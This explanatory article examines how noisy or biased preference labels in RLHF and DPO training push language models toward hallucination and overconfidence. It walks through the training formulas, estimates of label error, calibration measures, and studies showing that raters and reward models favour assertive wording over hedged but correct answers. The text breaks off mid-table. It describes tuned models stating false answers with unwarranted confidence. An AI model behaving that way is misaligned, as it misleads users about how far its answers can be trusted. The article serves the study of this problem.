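# How noisy preference labels affect hallucination and overconfidence in language models

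## What do preference tuning, label noise and overconfidence mean?

Preference tuning is a stage in training language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, a person or another model labels one answer in each pair as better, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Many of these labels are wrong or open to dispute. Someone comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject may pick the one that sounds surer, and if that answer is false, training pushes the model slightly towards stating falsehoods with confidence. Whether such labels lead to more hallucination (false or invented claims stated as fact) or more overconfidence depends on how training turns labels into behaviour, and on how one defines overconfidence.

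### From a question to a tuned model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches it many facts but not the habit of answering questions. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). If a prompt asked what year the Suez Canal opened, a contractor might write "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869."

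The fine-tuned model then generates several answers to each new prompt. Suppose two of them are "The Suez Canal opened in 1867" and "I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain." A labeller marks one as better. (At OpenAI the labellers ranked four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.) A careful labeller with an encyclopedia would choose the answer with 1869, but one in a hurry might well choose the other. The dataset records only which answer the labeller chose, not the reason for the choice.

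There are two common ways to train on such pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset,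 where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

The language model then trains against these scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

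Here $\pi$ is the model under training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and over answers that the model itself generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ controls how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without it, training for high scores would push the model towards answers that the reward model misjudges.

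What $\beta$ does becomes clearer from the exact solution of this problem, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal model $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the score gap and $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Actual training may not come close to this optimum, but a small $\beta$ lets a modest difference in score become a near-certain choice of answer.

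Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the second method, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that the score appears as a function of the model's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

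The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is the margin, $m$, so the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. At the start, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO experiments, a margin of 10 reduces the loss to 0.31. Each pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so the pairs with the most weight are those where the model, relative to its starting point, most favors the rejected answer. A wrong label therefore gets more weight when the model favors the answer that the label wrongly rejects.

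Neither method's formula includes a term for truth. If the hurried labeller picked the 1867 answer, both methods raise its odds over its rival. The two Suez answers differ in both year and wording, but the label applies to the whole answer, so choosing the 1867 answer rewards its false date and assured tone together.

### Wrong labels and disputed labels

Label noise means labels that differ from what careful, informed judgement would give. In the simplest case, a labeller makes a random slip, such as misreading or clicking on the wrong side. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, in which each label is reversed with probability $\eta$, called the flip rate, whatever the pair contains. Assuming the same flip rate for every pair is convenient, and most of the theory of noisy preferences relies on it.

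Real labelling errors are seldom spread so evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as depending on the content and on how the two answers relate. Labellers may make more errors on hard prompts without favouring either answer; *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Or the errors may favour some feature of the answers, such as length or a confident tone. This is systematic noise, as when the labeller who did not know the date chose the surer answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data.

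The word "asymmetric" can be confusing because some papers use it for errors that are more common when the first answer of a pair is the better one. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that such noise is equivalent to symmetric flipping, since one can always swap the order of the answers. However, swapping the order does not affect an error that depends on the wording of the answers.

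When several people label the same pair, a majority vote reduces independent errors but can amplify errors that most labellers share. If each labeller independently errs 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time, and a majority of five 6%. But if 80% of labellers would choose the confident wrong answer in a particular pair, a majority of three chooses it 90% of the time, more often than a single labeller would. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that some labelling inconsistencies depend on how the prompt is framed, and that aggregation may not remove them.

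Labellers can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. If both Suez answers gave the year 1869, one in five words and the other with a paragraph on the canal's history, either label would be defensible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the labellers split between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, so taste and error can both affect the same pair. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise"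 for slips and unclear guidelines and treats differences of belief or experience as signal. That seems right in principle, but standard training pipelines reduce the votes to one winner per pair, which makes a split vote indistinguishable from a unanimous one.

### What counts as a model's confidence

A model's confidence in "1869" can mean at least three things. The first is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each option letter by the total over all the letters. For free text, a common choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from getting a low score merely because they are long. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. The second is the percentage the model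 states when asked for one along with its answer. The third is the answer's wording, which may include a hedge such as "I think" or be a flat assertion. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users see only the text, so they can judge the model's confidence only from the stated percentage and the wording.

These measures agree surprisingly little. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks and compared the ratings with the probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Measured overconfidence also depends on how the model is asked to respond. In *Different Facets of Verbalised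 Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the cases that called for doubt when it used words, in 27% when the test was whether it would abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number.

The measurements give little support for treating token probability as the model's real confidence and the other two measures as more or less faithful reflections of it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded them. The answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. To interpret a finding that tuning made a model "more confident", one therefore needs to know which measure the researchers used and how they elicited it.

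### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made familiar in machine learning. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

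$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $m$ is the bin number, not the margin. $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions, four with 40% confidence and six with 90% confidence. It gets one of the first four right and four of the other six. With one bin for confidence up to 50% and another for anything higher, the lower bin has 25% accuracy and 40% confidence, a gap of 0.15. The upper bin has 67% accuracy and 90% confidence, a gap of 0.23. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.20. This model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins, but an underconfident model can have the same ECE because the formula ignores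 the sign of each gap.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten answers include five right and five wrong, which makes 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 11, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70.

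A model can score very well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave five right answers at 99% confidence and five wrong ones at 95%, it would rank them perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, but its mean confidence would be 97% and its accuracy 50%, for an ECE of 0.47. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a model reports 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset that Kim and Kang tested, stated confidence had a respectable average AUROC of 0.702 but a poor average ECE of 0.433.

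Ranking matters for hallucination because a model whose confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones could withhold its doubtful answers and lose few correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5% by abstaining.

### Wrong more often, or wrong with more confidence

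Tuning can damage the ten-answer model in two separate ways. The model can lose a fact, so that the one right answer among the doubtful ones becomes wrong. Or it can give the same ten answers but state the four doubtful ones with 90% confidence instead of 40%.

| | Right answers | Mean confidence | Wrong answers at 90% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5 of 10 | 70% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
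| One doubtful answer turns from right to wrong | 4 of 10 | 70% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| The four doubtful answers rise to 90% | 5 of 10 | 90% | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

ECE rises in both cases, but the model becomes more confident only in the last row. A higher ECE after preference tuning is therefore not enough to show that confidence grew; one also needs the accuracy and mean confidence before and after. The number of confident errors, which are wrong answers given with confidence above a stated threshold (90% here, often 95% in the literature), distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 2 in one and rises from 2 to 5 in the other.

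The word "hallucination" is ambiguous in the same way. Many evaluations count every wrong answer as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors, because they see a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis the user can check. If the correct year is not 1867, a model that goes from "I think it was 1867" before tuning to "It was 1867" afterwards has one more hallucination under their definition, but the same number under the broader one.

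## How often are preference labels wrong, and in which direction?

Large preference datasets don't include correct answers to check the labels against, so researchers can't count the wrong labels directly. Instead, they compare raters with one another, compare labels with a reward model's scores, or have experts recheck a sample. The first two methods tend to find disagreement on 20 to 30% of pairs, but only part of that disagreement is error. Expert checking gives the clearest evidence on the direction of the errors. In the main experiment of this kind, ordinary raters missed most factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident.

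### Agreement between raters

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Turning that into an error rate requires an assumption about why raters disagree. Suppose every pair has one right label, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

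and 73% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%.

The 16% estimate of label errors counts disagreements between raters as errors. *Diverging Preferences* found that many disagreements are matters of taste, so counting them pushes the estimate up. The estimate also misses mistakes that raters share, because they agree with one another in those cases, and this pushes it down.

Agreement also depends on what raters have to judge. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark answers for specific faults. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals because raters may have to look things up.

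### Labels that contradict a reward model

Collecting second opinions on a whole dataset is expensive. A cheaper check is to train a reward model and list the pairs in which it scores the rejected answer higher. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLTHF* for two widely used sets of human labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples in which people compared assistant replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR has 93,000 in which they compared summaries of Reddit posts. Although the reward model was trained on these same labels, its scores contradicted 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Xu and colleagues reversed all the contradicted labels and treated the result as the ground truth for their other experiments.

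Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five open datasets with the reward model FsfairX. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX scored the preferred answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and HelpSteer's from human ratings, so the machine labels did no better on this check than the human ones. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which should have made it more likely to agree with that dataset. It disagreed less often with the labels in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs. The makers of that dataset produced the rejected answers by inserting bugs into working code, so they knew in advance which answer was better.

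A reward model can contradict a label that isn't wrong. Suppose 70% of well-informed people prefer the shorter of two correct answers. An ideal reward model would score the shorter answer higher and so contradict the 30% of labels that favor the longer one, even though none of those labels is a mistake. Other contradictions come from near-ties. As Djuhera and colleagues point out, GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary, and in HelpSteer the gaps between the reward model's scores cluster around zero.

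The reward model can also be wrong, and this matters most for systematic noise. If most raters favour confident wording, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to score it higher. Its scores would then conflict with the labels of the minority who chose the hedged true answer, and reversing those labels would introduce errors. Such checks are better at finding isolated slips than mistakes most raters share.

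### Does correcting the suspect labels help?

Retraining offers a test of whether the contradicted labels were wrong. Let $f$ be the fraction of labels that the reward model contradicts, and $q$ the share of those that really are wrong. Reversing them all removes $fq$ errors and introduces $f(1-q)$ new ones, so

$$\text{change in error rate} = f(1-2q)$$

Reversing the contradicted labels therefore reduces the error rate only if more than half of them were wrong. In HH-RLHF, where $f$ is 25%, reversing them would lower the error rate by 5 percentage points if 60% were wrong, and raise it by 5 points if 40% were.

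Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model twice, once on the original labels and once on the reversed ones. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model on about 4,000 test prompts. Djuhera and colleagues ran a related test on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human preferences, but deleted the contradicted pairs instead of reversing them. They scored the models on two groups of standard benchmarks.

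| Dataset and model | Change to the data | Measure | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 25% of labels reversed | Win rate over SFT model | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 20% of labels reversed | Win rate over SFT model | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | Contradicted pairs deleted | Two benchmark averages | 63.46 and 39.21 | 63.98 and 39.61 |
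| HelpSteer3, Qwen-2.5-7B | Contradicted pairs deleted | Two benchmark averages | 65.74 and 47.44 | 66.02 and 47.73 |

With 4,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1 point. The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is well beyond that, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR is smaller than the standard error. If win rates track the correctness of labels, the HH-RLHF result means most of the contradicted labels were wrong, and so at least one in eight labels in the whole dataset was wrong. The TL;DR gain is too small to show whether most of the contradicted labels in that dataset were wrong.

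Another result in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that win rates track correctness. Xu and colleagues' method starts with GPT-4o labels, has humans correct selected pairs, and trains a reward model on the result to relabel the whole dataset. On test data, that reward model matched the supposed ground truth about 90% of the time. Yet on HH-RLHF, the model trained on its labels beat the SFT model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the model trained on the ground truth. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method's filtering of noisy pairs. Consistent labels may also be easier to learn from, whether or not they are right. If so, that may explain part of the gain from reversing labels too. The judge was asked to favor helpful, harmless and concise answers, so the win rates don't show whether either model had become more accurate.

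The deletion test supports the same conclusion, but the gains are only 0.3 to 0.5 points. When Djuhera and colleagues instead kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score gaps, performance fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. That filter removes many correctly ordered pairs along with the contradicted ones, so pairs with similar scores may carry useful information, or the model may have learned less from the smaller dataset.

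Their best-known result comes from UltraMix, a curated mixture that produced much larger gains. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 53.96 to 56.04, and a Qwen model's from 59.56 to 62.05. However, the curation also selected for clear prompts, difficulty, high-scoring answers and a particular balance of tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing bad labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama model went from 56.78 to 63.32. This increase may not reflect better factual accuracy, because UltraFeedback, which contributed to both mixtures, took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA.

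Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't eliminate labeling errors. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the GPT-4o baseline's labels matched the reversed labels 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave win rates of 49.2% and 59.2%, slightly below the 51.0% and 59.4% from training on the original human labels.

### Two suspect labels

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that estimates the probability that each label is correct. The estimate combines the probability, according to the model, that the preferred answer really is better with the reliability of whoever supplied the label. The method updates both during training. The paper includes two example pairs with very low estimates, both from a dataset built on UltraFeedback prompts.

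The first prompt asks for the topic of a short text about *The Concubine*, a South Korean historical film. The reply must be only a number from 1 to 14, and the number for films is 13. Both answers correctly give 13 but break the rule by adding a short explanation. The rejected answer stops there, while the preferred answer goes on to invent more texts and classify them, getting several wrong. The method estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct.

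The second prompt asks for a noun phrase that explains a pronoun in the sentence "the man lifted the boy onto his shoulders." Both answers begin with "the man's shoulders". The rejected answer adds only an alternative phrasing in brackets, while the preferred one continues with a long list of unrelated sentences about subjects such as a singer, a professor and an elephant. The estimate for this pair was 1.1%.

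The labels look wrong, but neither pair shows a confident falsehood beating a hedged truth, because the two answers in each pair gave the same reply to the actual question. If these labels favor anything, it is length. Two hand-picked cases can't show how common such errors are. Cao and colleagues say that 20 to 40% of pairs in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent", but they take that range from earlier work, and inconsistent labels include honest disagreements.

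They also applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 people supplied each label. Most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a minority had much lower ones, even when the researchers started by assuming that annotators were more reliable. Bad labels may therefore come mostly from relatively few people. But the method infers reliability from how well someone's labels fit the model's predictions, so it could mistake a careful annotator with unusual tastes for a careless one.

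### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects judgements of fact by varying the tone of model answers and having experts check the facts. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. Other answers had no such instruction, and two further settings varied the complexity of the language.

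This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. They left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had increased from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The table shows the percentage of the remaining answers in which each group found a factual error.

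| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

If the researchers' sample was representative and their judgements were right, crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the erroneous answers in the cautious setting, 79% with no instruction and 91% in the assertive setting. The true shares could be higher, because crowdworkers may have marked errors in some answers that had none. The two groups ranked the settings in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the researchers finding the most there.

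The expert figures come from small samples. If the 300 answers were split evenly over five settings, each would have about 60, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and may be chance. The rate was lower for cautious answers because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The main finding is better supported, though still uncertain. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers was about 17 points wider in the assertive setting than in the cautious one, a little more than twice the standard error for samples of that size. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

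Complexity had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors were about the same for complex and simple answers, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones (18.6%) than in the simple ones (25.0%).

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the missed errors. As an attention check in an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower over 97% of the time. But they also judged them less factual, even though the instructions were to assess facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor general impression of the answers seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. A confident tone could similarly create a good impression that makes crowdworkers less likely to notice errors.

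The crowdworkers also had little time. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was £0.60 for examining two answers for seven kinds of error, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. Better-paid specialists with more time might well catch more errors, so these figures shouldn't be applied to every labelling project.

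Raters may notice an error without letting it affect the label. Hosking and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Overall scores matched the errors more closely when raters had just checked the answer for errors than when they had not. The wording and order of the questions raters are asked can therefore change how much accuracy counts, even for the same answers.

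Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings, and answers from the cautious setting scored lowest. Some of the cautious answers deserved their low scores, so this pattern may not be a bias. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in the cautious setting said it didn't know much about it and offered to explain ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is responding to missing content as well as tone. A cleaner test would change only the hedges and ask raters to choose between two answers, as in preference labelling.

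This preference may also carry over into trained models. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the models differed in much more than their use of RLHF.

Missed errors could make labels wrong more often in one direction than the other, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose raters reject any answer in which they notice a false claim, and otherwise choose the more confident answer 60% of the time. Suppose they notice 9% of errors in confident answers and 57% in cautious ones, the highest rates consistent with the table. A confident false answer would then beat a cautious true one in 55% of comparisons (0.91 × 0.6), while a cautious false answer would beat a confident true one in only 17% (0.43 × 0.4). The 60% is an assumption, and real raters don't always reject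 answers when they notice errors. But the example shows why a single flip rate can be misleading. If a tenth of a dataset consisted of such pairs, half of each kind, they would add less than 4 percentage points to its overall error rate, even though more than half of the labels on pairs with a confident false answer would be wrong.

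## Do reward models learn to favour confident wording?

Most of the reward models tested score an answer lower if it opens with a hedge, and higher if it ends with a high confidence rating. The penalty for hedging can make an unhedged wrong answer score higher than a hedged right one. It is less clear how much of this bias reaches the language model. In the most detailed training experiment, stated confidence rose sharply in only one of two models, and only when the training prompts included a request to state it.

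### Hedges lose points, but emphasis doesn't gain them

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on OpenAssistant's open-source reward model, whose training data included HH-RLHF and three other preference datasets. They paired questions about countries' capitals with only the opening words of a reply, which named no city. Plain openings such as "The answer is" averaged 4.03, emphatic openings such as "I'm 100% certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" averaged -1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the plain and hedged averages corresponds to a 99.7% probability of preferring the plain opening.

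The labels behind the reward model were much more balanced. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a hedged answer was preferred about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They also favoured plain answers over emphatic ones, so they were biased against hedging but not in favour of emphasis.

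This distinction matters because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and to look it up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. A model can therefore start to sound overconfident just by dropping its hedges, even if it never adds words like "definitely". Counting emphatic phrases wouldn't detect this change, and discouraging them in training wouldn't reverse it.

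The label counts and the reward model's scores aren't comparable, so they don't show that the model turned a small skew in the labels into a large one in its scores. The label counts come from complete answers, which differed in many ways besides how confidently they were worded. The scores come from fragments with no answer in them, which may have been unusual inputs for a model trained on full replies. Emphatic fragments also scored 3.2 points below plain ones, although the labels barely disfavoured emphasis.

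### Attaching a confidence rating to an answer

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only its stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using nearly 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They began each prompt with an instruction to give an answer and then rate confidence in its accuracy or helpfulness from 0 to 10. They attached a random high rating (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to the answers.

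Leng and colleagues added high or low confidence ratings to answers and scored them with ArmoRM, a reward model for RLHF. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence version for 97% of the better answers, but also for 87% of the worse ones, where an ideal reward model would score the low-confidence version higher. When the worse answer had a high rating and the better answer a low one, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither had a rating.

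They later repeated the tests without the instruction that explained the ratings. The table shows percentages for five of the models, leaving out ties.

| Reward model | Worse answer wins, no ratings | Worse answer rated high beats better answer rated low | High rating preferred on the same worse answer | The same test without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 | 59 | 87 | 53 |
| FsfairX | 13 | 65 | 87 | 69 |
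| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 52 | 82 | 59 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 19 | 27 | 67 | 39 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 25 | 36 | 59 | 62 |

Removing the instruction weakened the bias in most models and reversed it in StableLM, so part of the effect depends on how the prompt presents the number. With the instruction, "Confidence: 2" signals that the answer is probably poor, and a reward model may lower the score for that reason.

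Noisy labels are also unlikely to have taught this bias directly. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence ratings nor answers that include them. The reward models must have learned the bias from something else, perhaps from the treatment of hedges in their training data or from associations formed in pretraining.

### Two ways to repair the reward

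Leng and colleagues first compared publicly available models before and after preference tuning. One pair came from Llama 3 8B, tuned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. The other came from Tulu 2 7B, tuned with DPO. Before tuning, the models' stated confidence covered a broad range, but afterwards most ratings were near the top of the scale.

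They then trained their own models, starting from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One run used ordinary PPO. Another added the rating instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model scored stated confidence along with the answer. The remaining runs tested two fixes.

PPO-M repairs the reward model before the language model trains on it. Leng and colleagues took existing preference pairs, favouring those with a large quality gap, and made a high-rated and a low-rated copy of each answer. They then fine-tuned the reward model to minimise

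$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{\text{high}})-r(x,y_w^{\text{low}})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_l^{\text{low}})-r(x,y_l^{\text{high}})\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score the preferred answer $y_w$ higher with a high rating than with a low one, and the second trains it to do the reverse for the rejected answer $y_l$. Before this step, the reward model for Llama scored the high rating above the low one on 94% of RewardBench's worse answers. Afterwards that share fell to 38%, while the model's ranking of answers without ratings hardly changed.

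However, PPO-M uses the preference label to determine whether an answer deserves confidence. If a rater chose a false Suez date over a true one, this loss would train the reward model to favour high confidence in the false date. Selecting pairs with a large quality gap may not remove such errors if most raters share them. Even a correct label shows only that one answer is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

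PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is and changes how training uses its scores. When the language model gives an answer with a rating, the method removes the rating, scores the bare answer, and compares the score with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar r$ is the running average, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with a rating of 9 out of 10, and only 2.2 with a rating of 1. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 with a rating of 9, and 1.8 with a rating of 1.

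This formula rewards confidence in answers with above-average scores, which aren't necessarily correct. Because the reward changes linearly with $s$, the best rating is always 10 or 0, depending on whether the expected score is above average. A model that fully followed this incentive would never give a rating of 7 out of 10, even for answers it gets right 70% of the time.

### What happened to stated confidence

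Leng and colleagues tested the trained models on six datasets of maths, science, common-sense and professional questions. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the average ECE over the six datasets.

| Model and answer style | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with rating instruction | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
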